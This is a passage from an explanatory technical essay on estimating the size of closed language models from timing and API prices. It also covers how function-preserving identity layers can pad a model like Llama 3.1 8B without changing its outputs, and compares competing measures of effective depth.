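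Even for OpenAI's models, a change in *γ* doesn't necessarily mean a change in size. It fell by 59% between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which would imply a much shallower or narrower model under NightVision's equation. But the fitted time for a 50,000-token prompt rose from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds, and a smaller model of the same design on the same hardware should have been faster at every prompt length. A new attention design or a different way of serving the model would better explain both changes.

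Measuring commercial services also required precautions that are unnecessary on a private test server, mainly against prompt caching. Ellis and colleagues built their prompts by repeating a fixed passage. If a commercial service had cached that passage, there would be little prefill left to time. Epoch AI put a new 16-digit number near the start of every prompt, so that the server could reuse only about the first 2,050 tokens. Keeping those first tokens constant also reduced the noise, though the researchers could only guess why. For Claude Sonnet 5 at 100,000 tokens, the typical deviation fell from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds.

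### GPT-4o's size from its speed and price

Estimates of the most famous closed models have usually relied only on the speed at which users receive tokens, the price, and a calculation of what the hardware can do. Erdil (2024) used this approach in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* to argue that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters.

Erdil started from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and took its size to be 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely repeated but unofficial figure. At the end of 2024, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. Its successor GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and produced at most about 55 tokens per second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150. Erdil then calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 GPUs, at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A version about an eighth of the size could comfortably exceed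 100 tokens per second at a price that left OpenAI a plausible profit. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, so Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters, though he says this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Speed alone supports a weaker conclusion. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4, the square-root rule from the previous section implies that GPT-4o is 3 to 7 times smaller, with about 240 to 540 billion parameters. The lower estimate therefore also depends on the price and on a guess about OpenAI's markup.

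The markup matters even more in Erdil's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model produced about 60 tokens per second at $15 per million tokens. Erdil thought a company with a very well optimised setup might have served the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He nevertheless guessed that Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, mainly because he expected Anthropic to charge well above cost. He also took into account that the model hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

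OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their models' sizes, so these estimates could not be checked. Open models independently supported the general conclusion that leading models had become smaller since GPT-4, though not the individual estimates. Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index of benchmarks. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says such estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more and proposes instead measuring how many obscure facts a model knows.

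### Regressing price on size

Prices are easier to collect than speeds because every provider publishes them. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026), Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti used only prices, with data on about 276 models from the website LLM Stats as of April 2026. They fitted a power law relating price per million input tokens to size for the models with known parameter counts. They preferred input prices because they worried that reasoning models would distort output prices.

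Across all years, the fit explained 46% of the variation. The correlation between size and input price rose from 0.38 for 2024 models to 0.55 for 2025 models and 0.80 for 2026 models. Premoli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that prices increasingly reflect scale, but they note that the mix of available models may have changed. The 2026 data also cover less than four months.

They then inverted each year's power law to estimate the sizes of closed models.

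| Model | Released | Input price | Estimated parameters | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,030,000 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
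| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues dismiss the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro as probably inaccurate, because no other model was as expensive and the fit is reliable only within the range of its data. The same objection applies to the rest of the table. The largest of the 93 open models in Li's calibration set has 1.6 trillion parameters. If the price data end at a similar size, every estimate in the table is an extrapolation, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 extrapolates by a factor of almost 30.

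The estimates are also extremely sensitive to price. In the fitted curves, price rises more slowly than size, so a given difference in price implies a proportionally larger difference in size. The published 2026 estimates grow with the square of the price, so doubling a model's price quadruples its estimated size. The 2025 estimates grow with roughly the cube, so doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by about eight. With the 2026 curve, GPT-5.2 would have 5.6 trillion parameters instead of 74 trillion.

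Part of this sensitivity comes from fitting price to size and then inverting the result. When two quantities are only moderately correlated, the line that best predicts price from size differs from the line that best predicts size from price. The 2026 fit explains 58% of the variation, so a direct prediction of size would grow with price to the power of about 1.2 instead of the square. Doubling the price would then multiply the estimate by only 2.2.

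If Claude Opus 4.7 had the published figure of 46 trillion parameters and all of them were active, processing a million input tokens would take roughly 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 running at full speed would take about 26 hours to do that, which costs about $51 at $2 an hour, or ten times what Anthropic charges. The model could be that large only if it used a small fraction of its parameters for each token, or ran on much cheaper hardware.

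A more likely explanation is that closed models have higher markups than the openly available models used to fit the curve. Under the 2026 curve, a markup three times the usual one multiplies a model's estimated size by nine.

The curve also turns price differences unrelated to size into differences in estimated size. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens, or $10 in fast mode, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). The 2026 curve would therefore give 46 trillion parameters for the standard service and 184 trillion for the fast one. The programmer Simon Willison reported that two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the same price and that both prices were due to double on 1 December 2026, which would have quadrupled the models' estimated sizes. The smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen cost $1.50 when the two larger models cost $2.

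The ratio between input and output prices also varies between companies. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 costs $2 for input and $6 for output, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If size grew with the square of price, Claude Opus 4.8 would be about 6 times larger than Grok 4.5 based on input prices and about 17 times larger based on output prices.

### The premises of the argument

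All of these methods rely on the same argument. If an ordinary model of a given size, in which every layer does useful work, would take about as long or cost about as much as the hidden model when run efficiently on known hardware, then the hidden model is probably about that size. Estimates from price also require the provider's markup to be known or at least typical.

| Premise | Duddu and colleagues | Ellis and colleagues | Erdil on GPT-4o | Premoli and colleagues |
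|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hardware | Controlled: same processor | Tested on a change of GPU | Assumed: H200 | Assumed |
| Ordinary architecture | Assumed | Partly tested; Qwen 3.5 deviates | Assumed: scaled-down GPT-4 | Assumed |
| Efficient serving | Controlled: own machine | Controlled: one request at a time | Assumed | Assumed |
| Every layer does work | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

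A wrong assumption usually biases the estimate in a predictable direction. If the hardware is faster than the observer thinks, the model seems smaller than it is. Hardware twice as fast as expected halves NightVision's estimate of depth and, under the square-root rule, quarters the estimated parameter count. Inefficient serving has the opposite effect, because the observer attributes the delay to extra layers. NightVision misses layers that use linear attention, and an estimate can miss most of the parameters in a mixture of experts.

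Outsiders can check some of these premises. Epoch AI's long-prompt measurements in effect test the architecture premise, since a straight line suggests that NightVision's equation should not be used. Hardware is harder to check, though a provider may announce it, as OpenAI did for its service on Cerebras chips. Efficiency is harder still, because outsiders can't clearly infer batch sizes or idle time from a response.

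None of the four methods can detect whether every layer contributes to the model's output. A server takes the same time to multiply a vector by a layer's matrices however much they contribute. NightVision would therefore count a layer that contributes nothing like any other and, at Llama 3.1 8B's width, add 218 million parameters to its estimate. That would be correct as a parameter count and would mislead only someone who took it as a sign of ability. Duddu and colleagues recommended adding dummy layers as a defence against their own attack, though this would slow the model's answers.

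## Identity layers: how a model grows without changing its answers

A layer that passes its input through unchanged is easy to build. Engineers insert such layers into a trained model to enlarge it, then train the larger model further. Layer padding adds the same kind of layer without the further training.

### Function-preserving expansion

A function-preserving expansion is any enlargement of a network that leaves its input-output function exactly as it was. If *f* is the original network with weights *θ*, and *g* is the larger one with weights *θ′*, then

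*f*(*x*; *θ*) = *g*(*x*; *θ′*) for every input *x*.

For a language model, *x* is the text so far and the output is the full list of scores for the next token. Matching all of these scores is a much stricter condition than matching benchmark results, since two models can each answer 70% of an exam correctly and miss different questions.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced the technique at Google to save training time. Developers who compared many network designs usually trained each one from scratch, which could take as long as a month for a large network. Chen and colleagues instead set up each larger network to compute the same function as a smaller one they had already trained. The larger network therefore started out performing as well as the smaller one, and further training could improve it. In their tests on image classifiers, a deepened network reached good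 accuracy much faster than an identical one that started from random weights.

One way to deepen a network without changing its output is to insert a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by this matrix returns the same vector. The layer then applies a non-linear activation function, which must also leave the vector unchanged. The rectified linear function replaces negative numbers with zero, so applying it a second time has no effect. The logistic sigmoid, common in older networks, would turn 0.5 into about 0.62, so the method doesn't work with it.

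Residual layers avoid this difficulty because they return their input unchanged when the added part is zero. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) used this property to build identity layers for image networks. Transformers are made of residual layers, so the same approach works for language models.

### The proof for a Llama layer

A Llama layer adds two updates to the vector *h*, first from attention (giving *h′*) and then from the feed-forward part (giving *h″*). Both updates end with a matrix multiplication. In the attention part, the heads produce a vector *a*, which the layer multiplies by the output matrix *W*ₒ. In the feed-forward part, the layer produces a longer vector *b* and multiplies it by a final matrix *W*₃. If every entry of *W*ₒ and *W*₃ is zero, then

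*h′* = *h* + *a* × 0 = *h*

*h″* = *h′* + *b* × 0 = *h′* = *h*

and the layer returns exactly what it received. Some transformers also add a constant vector, or bias, after these multiplications, and that must be zero as well. Llama has no such biases.

*Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) proves this result for transformers, along with equivalent results for five other ways to enlarge them. The six methods are composable, so engineers can combine them freely or apply them at different points during training.

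The proof makes no assumption about *a* and *b*, so the matrices that produce them can hold any values. In Llama 3.1 8B, *W*ₒ has 16.8 million parameters and *W*₃ has 58.7 million. The other 142.6 million parameters of an identity layer, or 65%, can take any value. An engineer can fill them with random numbers or copy them from a trained layer. If they are copied, most of the identity layer looks like any other layer.

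The whole model's output is also unchanged. An original layer that follows an identity layer receives the same vector as before, so it computes the same result. This holds all the way up the stack, so the final hidden vector is the same, and so are the scores for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Attention doesn't change this, because each original layer uses only its own keys and values, not those of an identity layer. The output is the same whether the identity layers follow each original layer or all sit at the top.

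"The same answers" therefore means the same probability for every possible next token. Two runs can still produce different texts if the server picks tokens at random, as with the original model.

### Identity layers without zero matrices

An engineer can also build an identity layer in which no matrix is zero. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses pairs of neurons. Both neurons in a pair have the same incoming weights, so they always compute the same number. Their outgoing weights are equal in size but opposite in sign, so their contributions add up to zero.

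In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 intermediate values in the feed-forward part would form 7,168 such pairs, and the 32 attention heads would form 16. Heads in the same group already share keys and values, so only the queries in each pair would need to match. Painter used the same kind of cancellation for image networks.

This version is mathematically exact but slightly less reliable on a computer, because the server rounds as it adds up thousands of numbers. If it doesn't add the two numbers in a pair directly to each other, a tiny remainder can be left over.

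### Whether the digits also match

The proof above uses real numbers, which computers only approximate. The resulting rounding matters less when the last matrices are zero. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, worked out when the two models produce the same bits.

- All values inside the identity layer must be finite. On a computer, zero times infinity gives an error value called NaN ("not a number"), which would then spread through the rest of the model.
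- No entry of the incoming vector may be negative zero. Computers store +0 and −0 differently, and adding +0 to −0 gives +0. The number is the same but one bit changes.
- The server must carry out the original calculations with the same software and in the same order, because the order of additions affects rounding.

Khemais tested this on a very small Llama-style model with four layers and a hidden dimension of 128. Khemais inserted a new layer in the middle, compared 1,600 output scores bit by bit, and found no differences. The new layer used a variant called a zero gate, which multiplies the layer's whole update by a single number that starts at zero. The test ran on a CPU with 32-bit numbers, and Khemais has not yet repeated it on a GPU or with the 16-bit numbers that most servers use.

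In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) grew a larger model from 12 layers to 48 and from 253 million parameters to 857 million. Whether Lok used zero gates or zero output matrices, the largest difference in any score on a batch of test text was 0.00.

Small differences in the output could still appear on a commercial service. A padded model may need more GPUs than the original, and splitting the original layers differently across them changes the order of additions. But any change of server would do the same, and some GPU software varies the order even between two runs of the same model.

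### Why the position of the normalisation matters

Llama normalises a copy of the vector before each part of the layer, then adds that part's output to the original, unnormalised vector. Some image models normalise each part's output before adding it. A part that outputs zero still adds nothing, as Gesmundo and Maile point out, because normalising a zero vector gives zero. The normalisation step must not add a constant, so Wang and colleagues set all of that step's weights to zero in the added layers.

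The original transformer and BERT, an early language model, normalise after the addition. Their layers compute Norm(*x* + *F*(*x*)), where *F* stands for attention or the feed-forward part. If *F* is zero, the layer returns Norm(*x*) instead of *x*. For example, if *x* has the two entries 1 and 7, the average of their squares is 25. A normalisation that divides by the square root of this average gives 0.2 and 1.4, so the next layer would receive a vector five times too small.

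Wang and colleagues solve this using the fact that normalising a vector twice has the same effect as normalising it once. The original layer still computes *F* and normalises, but an engineer can move the learned scaling that usually follows into the added layer. The added layer, which has *F* = 0, normalises again. This changes nothing, and the layer then applies the scaling. Together, the two layers do exactly what the original layer did. However, the added layer isn't an identity layer, and the engineer has to edit a trained layer to add it.

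### Why copies of trained layers don't qualify

A simpler way to deepen a model is to repeat some of its trained layers, which engineers call depth up-scaling or stacking. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) is the best-known example. The method takes two copies of a model, removes the last few layers from one and the first few from the other, and joins the rest. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) applies it to Llama 3.1 8B by placing layers 9 to 32 on top of layers 1 to 24. The result has 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters, which agrees with the figure of 218 million per layer.

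Copying a trained layer changes the model's function. The original layer turns *x* into *x* + *F*(*x*), and the copy then adds *F*(*x* + *F*(*x*)) to that result. The output stays the same only if this second update is zero, which is rare for a useful trained layer. SOLAR has a further problem at the join, where layer 9 now receives layer 24's output.

According to *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), duplicating a layer has little effect on the output of models that normalise first, as Llama does, but greatly reduces the performance of models that normalise after the addition. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes enlarging an 8-billion-parameter model by duplicating carefully chosen layers. Before any further training, the enlarged model scored about as well as the original on five benchmarks. SOLAR's developers found that performance fell after stacking but recovered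 quickly with further training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) states that stacking doesn't preserve the model's function, though it works well in practice as a starting point for training.

A careful comparison of a served model with a trusted copy could detect stacking, because a stacked model can give individual tokens different probabilities even when its average scores are similar. Comparing outputs can't reveal identity layers, because they don't change the probabilities.

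### What engineers do with the new layers

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) shows the normal use of identity layers in a language model. Its developers, mainly from the University of Hong Kong and Tencent, wanted to teach Meta's Llama 2 7B more programming and mathematics without damaging its other abilities. They divided its 32 layers into eight groups of four and added a copy of each group's last layer on top of the group, with the copy's two final matrices set to zero. The expanded model had 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters, and it gave the same answers as before.

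They then trained only the eight new layers, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 13.1% to 28.7%, while the score on MMLU, a general exam, went from 46.9% to 47.9%. The expansion alone did not improve the scores, but it provided extra weights that training could change while the original ones stayed fixed.

In a separate experiment on legal texts, the developers varied the number of new layers from 1 to 32. The version with 32 new layers has as many layers in total as the padded example below, but the developers trained its new layers. It averaged 65.2 across general and legal tasks, slightly below the 65.9 of the version with eight new layers.

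The position of the new layers also affects how well the model performs after training. A model with eight new layers spread throughout averaged 56.7 on general tasks after training, while one with all eight at the bottom averaged 29.4, even though both started out computing the same function as the original.

The need for further training also limits how engineers can build identity layers. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) doubled the depth of GPT-2-style models by placing an identity layer after every original layer. It set the normalisation weights in these new layers to zero, so that each part of the layer received and produced a zero vector. According to *LLaMA Pro*, this can fail in Llama models, whose feed-forward part multiplies two intermediate results together. When both are zero, a small change to the normalisation weights has no effect on the product, so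 training has no gradient for updating those weights.

In a more extreme case, Khemais found that a layer with both a zero gate and zero output matrices never learns, because changing either has no effect while the other remains zero. In a 600-step test, such a layer did not change while the rest of the model kept improving, so the overall training results gave little sign of the problem.

Someone who only wants a larger parameter count can use any of these constructions, including the one that can't learn. Lok's grown model had 604 million new parameters, but in the version with zero gates, small changes to the new layers' weights had no effect on the output before training. Only changes to the 36 gates, one number per new layer, could affect it.

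### Padding Llama 3.1 8B

Suppose an engineer places an identity layer after each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, as in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, and does no further training. The padded model has 64 layers and

8,029,995,008 + 32 × 218,103,808 = 15,009,316,864 parameters.

With the identity layers added, the file contains 15.0 billion parameters, 87% more than the original. At 16-bit precision, it grows from 16.1 to 30.0 gigabytes. The model's scores on every benchmark stay the same.

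The effect on speed depends on what the server does with the new layers. With executed padding, the server computes them for each request like any others. It reads their matrices from memory, carries out the multiplications and adds zero to the vector. The amount of weight data read per token rises from 15.0 to 29.0 gigabytes, so the minimum decode time on one H100 becomes

29.0 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 8.6 milliseconds per token,

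compared with 4.5 for the original. The maximum speed for a single user falls from 223 to about 116 tokens per second. The server also stores keys and values for the identity layers, which doubles the cache from 131 to 262 kilobytes per token. A conversation that fills the model's whole context then needs about 34 gigabytes of cache instead of 17.

When a model runs on several GPUs, each identity layer adds four exchanges of data between GPUs, just as any other layer does. The added layers double the number of exchanges per token from 128 to 256. With Erdil's minimum delay of 6.8 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges take at least 1.74 milliseconds per token instead of 0.87.

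With skipped padding, the extra layers exist only in the model file, or only in the published description. The server passes the vector directly from one original layer to the next, which gives the same result because the identity layers would have returned the vector unchanged. The server doesn't need to load them into GPU memory, so speed, memory use and running cost are the same as for the original model.

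The table compares the three cases at 16-bit precision. The times are minimums for one user on one H100, and the arithmetic and decode figures assume a short context.

| Signal | Original | Executed padding | Skipped padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the description | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Stated parameters | 8.0 billion | 15.0 billion | 15.0 billion |
| File size | 16.1 GB | 30.0 GB | 30.0 GB |
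| Hidden dimension | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Arithmetic per token | 15.0 billion operations | 29.0 billion operations | 15.0 billion operations |
| Arithmetic time for a 1,000-token prompt | 14 ms | 28 ms | 14 ms |
| Decode time per token | 4.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 4.5 ms |
| GPU memory for weights | 16.1 GB | 30.0 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Cache per token of context | 131 KB | 262 KB | 131 KB |
| Answers | – | same as original | same as original |

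If the skipped padding layers exist only in the model's description, the file is also 16.1 gigabytes. A provider that never releases the file has no need to make a larger one.

Executing the padding layers roughly doubles the minimum cost of generating text. At $2 an hour for the GPU, that cost rises from $2.49 to $4.80 per million output tokens for a single user, and from about $0.06 to $0.12 with 64 users who each have 1,000 tokens of context. The provider could also execute only some of the padding layers to get a speed between those of the original and the fully executed model. With 10 of the 32, the minimum decode time would be 5.8 milliseconds per token.

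Adding only layers gives a model unusual proportions if the provider wants a much larger parameter count. Reaching 70 billion parameters would take 284 identity layers, for a total of 316. Meta's own 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192. Anyone who read the padded model's description would probably find 316 layers of width 4,096 suspicious.

An engineer can also widen a model without changing its function. Chen and colleagues do this by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together they contribute what the original did. Gesmundo and Maile instead lengthen the hidden vector with entries that stay zero in every layer. The extra zeros lower the average that normalisation divides by, so the engineer has to multiply the normalisation weights by about 0.71 when the hidden dimension doubles from 4,096 to 8,192. *SCALE*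 (2025) lets the new entries be nonzero, but sets to zero every weight through which they could affect the old ones. Such a model could truthfully be described as having a hidden dimension of 8,192, but Ellis and colleagues' method would give the same estimate as for the original model, because widening leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

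## Nominal size and effective size

The padded Llama 3.1 8B has 15.0 billion parameters in 64 layers, and the original gives exactly the same answers with 8.0 billion parameters in 32 layers. Both counts are correct, so a claim about the padded model's size is meaningful only if it specifies whether the padding is counted.

### Five measures of size

- Nominal parameters: the number of values in the model's file or description.
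- Trained parameters: the number of those values that came from training.
- Nominal depth: the number of layers in the file or description.
- Effective depth: the number of layers that contribute materially to the output, under a stated measure.
- Smallest equivalent network: the fewest parameters with which any network could compute the same function.

Leviathan, a model uploaded in 2026 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, is an extreme example of the gap between nominal and effective size. It has 19 trillion parameters, all of them zero. In *Irresponsible*, a discussion thread on the model's page, Aleem called the upload an abuse of the site's ranking of models by size. Someone who appears to be the uploader accepted the criticism but replied that it proved the point, since parameter count is "a property of declared tensor shapes" and not evidence of training or capability.

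In a transformer of the usual design, a layer of zeros is an identity layer, and an output table of zeros gives every token the same score and therefore the same probability, whatever the prompt. At two bytes per parameter, the zeros would take 38 terabytes, but a commenter in the thread put the storage used at about 5 gigabytes, thanks to Hugging Face's compression.

| Measure | Padded Llama 3.1 8B | Leviathan | Original Llama 3.1 8B |
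|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal parameters | 15.0 billion | 19 trillion | 8.0 billion |
| Trained parameters | 8.0 billion | 0 | 8.0 billion |
| Nominal depth | 64 | as many as it declares | 32 |
| Effective depth | at most 32 | 0 | at most 32, depending on the measure |
| Smallest equivalent network | at most 8.0 billion | almost nothing | at most 8.0 billion |

The number of trained parameters seems to give the right answer in all three cases, but it is easy to inflate. An engineer can copy trained matrices into the free part of each identity layer, which adds 4.6 billion numbers that came from training to the padded model, for a total of 12.6 billion, without changing its output.

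### Finding the smallest equivalent network

The smallest equivalent network depends only on the function, so padding cannot change it. However, it is the hardest of the five to determine. Any network that computes the function gives an upper limit on the minimum size, but showing that no smaller one exists requires a proof.

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts studied this problem in 2023 for networks with a single hidden layer and tanh activation. An algorithm can quickly find the smallest equivalent network in this case, because a neuron is unnecessary only in a few situations. If its outgoing weights are zero, it doesn't affect the output. If its incoming weights are zero, it always produces the same number, which a constant in the next layer can replace. If two neurons have identical or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, one neuron can replace both, since tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*).

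Farrugia-Roberts also asked whether a slight change to a network's parameters could make it equivalent to one with a given smaller number of neurons. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Those proofs don't cover transformers. For deep networks in general, even finding the smallest exact equivalent is hard in the worst case. For any logical formula, an engineer can build a network that outputs 1 if its true-or-false inputs satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. If no inputs satisfy the formula, the smallest equivalent is a network that always outputs 0. A method that always found the smallest equivalent quickly would therefore quickly show whether any given formula can be satisfied, which is another NP-complete problem.

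Even if finding the smallest equivalent of a model is hard in the worst case, some padding is easy to detect. For example, anyone with the weights can identify a layer whose final matrices are zero. But for an ordinary trained model such as Llama 3.1 8B, no one knows how small an equivalent model could be.

### Trained layers that change very little

Researchers have had more success with the looser question of how many layers a trained model can lose without getting much worse. In 2024, two groups tested this by deleting layers that hardly changed the hidden vector.

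Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave each layer a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of cos(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is the vector that enters the layer, *y* is the vector that leaves it, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. An identity layer scores exactly 0. The researchers averaged over sample texts, then deleted the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining. After Llama 2 13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, its MMLU score fell only from 55.0% to 54.7%, according to the main results. (The paper's introduction says 52.2%.) The average over 13 benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 50.5.

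In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of consecutive layers. They chose the block with the smallest angle between its input and output vectors, and usually trained the shortened model briefly to repair the damage. Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy until 45% to 55% of the layers were removed, when it dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

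Most of the expendable layers were in the second half of the model, but the last layer was not expendable. Deleting it alone from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 13.4. Men and colleagues suggest that the layer's feed-forward part in effect acts as part of the final step that chooses a token.

### Why later layers have less influence

The main cause seems to be the residual form. Each layer adds its update to the same vector, and as that vector gets longer, an update of a given length changes its direction less. Suppose every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to all earlier ones. The fifth layer then turns the vector by 27 degrees and the 41st by 9 degrees. Their Block Influence scores are 0.106 and 0.012, although both updates have the same length and each adds a direction absent from the earlier updates.

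A model could learn to compensate with larger updates in later layers, but the usual training methods discourage large weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures each layer's update relative to the hidden vector in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply around the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models of 12 to 32 layers with otherwise identical settings and finds that layers in the deeper models are less useful and more interchangeable.

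Changing the residual form can reduce the problem. Figliolia and Millidge, in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, describe a model from the AI company Zyphra that stores the hidden vector's direction and length separately, so a late layer can turn the vector as easily as an early one. In one comparison, the hidden vector of an ordinary model grew to about 120 times the length of the vector in the new design. The new design lowered the training loss (the average prediction error) in every model they tested, by more than twice as much in the deepest model as in the shallowest.

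*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten designs at a fixed size of about 400 million parameters, so deeper models were narrower. In the standard design, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. In a design where every layer can read the outputs of all earlier layers, the same change lowered the loss from 2.751 to 2.718, and the loss was still falling at 70 layers. A design with several parallel hidden vectors also benefited from depth, although the benefit was no longer clear at 1.6 billion parameters.

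Training also affects how much a model uses its depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models which start shallow and gain layers during training use their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start. Two 64-layer models of different designs may therefore differ greatly in how much they benefit from their depth.

### Why "close to identity" isn't identity

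Even a Block Influence of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. The score also doesn't measure changes in length, so a layer that doubled the vector would score 0 even though it would halve the relative size of every later update.

Small changes can also matter much more for one task than for another. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, its MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score on XSum, which tests news summarisation, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning as soon as they removed any layers. Deleting an identity layer, by contrast, doesn't change the model's score on any task.

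The experiments by Csordás and colleagues help explain these results. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on the processing of later tokens. But it changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The layers in the second half seem to refine the next token's probabilities largely independently of each other. Most of that refinement can have no effect on a multiple-choice score, since a less precise distribution often still gives the correct letter the highest probability.

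Which layers look expendable also depends on the measure. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compares Block Influence, which mostly selects late layers for removal, with a measure of how errors propagate, which selects middle ones. Removing middle layers better preserved the model's ability to predict text, while removing late layers better preserved its performance on specific tasks. Poor choices badly damaged the models. Removing layers from the end raised perplexity to 62 in a Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model. In three attempts at removing random layers from the Mistral model, perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7.

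### Why measures of effective depth disagree

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the effective depth of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B in three ways, using a test of common-sense reasoning. The first measure is the layer at which updates stop cancelling parts of the hidden vector and start reinforcing them, and it gave an effective depth of 43. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the hidden vector at an earlier layer to get an early prediction. These predictions came close to the final one at layer 60 by one criterion and at layer 61 by the other.

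Hu and colleagues admit that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. One measure gave effective depths of 20, 1 and 24 for the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of questions.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, arrive at much smaller numbers. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, they report effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30. Their formula simplifies to

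effective depth = 1 ÷ (average similarity of the hidden vectors at two layers)

where the average covers all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

These numbers don't mean that only one or two layers are useful. Even if every layer adds an equally large and entirely new update, each hidden vector still contains all the earlier updates. The similarity between layers 10 and 20 is then 10/20, and the average over all pairs is slightly more than one half. The effective depth is 2*L*/(*L* + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers *L*. It is 1.94 for 32 layers, compared with about 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to similarities between the updates of different layers, and warn against concluding that the model's depth is wasted.

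Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure how much layers depend on each other. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the updates that two layers compute, the joint part is

*g*₂(*h* + *g*₁(*h*)) − *g*₂(*h*)

which is the difference that the first layer makes to the second layer's update. They divide its length by that of the second layer's update, and define similar quantities for larger groups.

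By this measure, the layers of a trained model are far from independent. In Pythia-410M, a small open model with published training checkpoints, the average for pairs of neighbouring layers rose from 0.35 before training to 0.62 after 134 billion tokens, the last checkpoint measured. For groups of six layers, it rose from 0.02 to 0.98. Subtracting the joint part from the hidden vector damaged predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length in all 35 combinations of model and group size.

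Layer padding is a simple test of all these measures because it does not change the function the model computes. The results below follow from the definitions.

| Measure | Identity layer after every layer | All identity layers at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers with Block Influence above 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hu and colleagues' logit-lens depth | about doubles | unchanged |
| Gahtan and colleagues' effective depth | unchanged | changes (from 1.94 to 1.57 in the idealised 32-layer model) |
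| Kim and Lim's joint part for neighbouring layers | 0 everywhere | 0 for every group that includes an identity layer |

The logit-lens depth is a position in the stack, so inserting layers below that position raises it. Kim and Lim's measure falls to zero because every group of neighbouring layers now includes one that does nothing, although the original layers depend on each other as before. Only the Block Influence count passes both tests, but it does not measure how much each layer contributes. A stated effective depth therefore needs to be accompanied by the name of the measure used. Someone who pads a model can raise or lower some of these numbers by choosing where to put the new layers.

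### What added parameters contribute after training

Lok also trained the enlarged model from the previous section to find out what its 604 million new parameters contributed. Lok counted the independent ways that small changes to the gates of the 36 new layers could alter the output.

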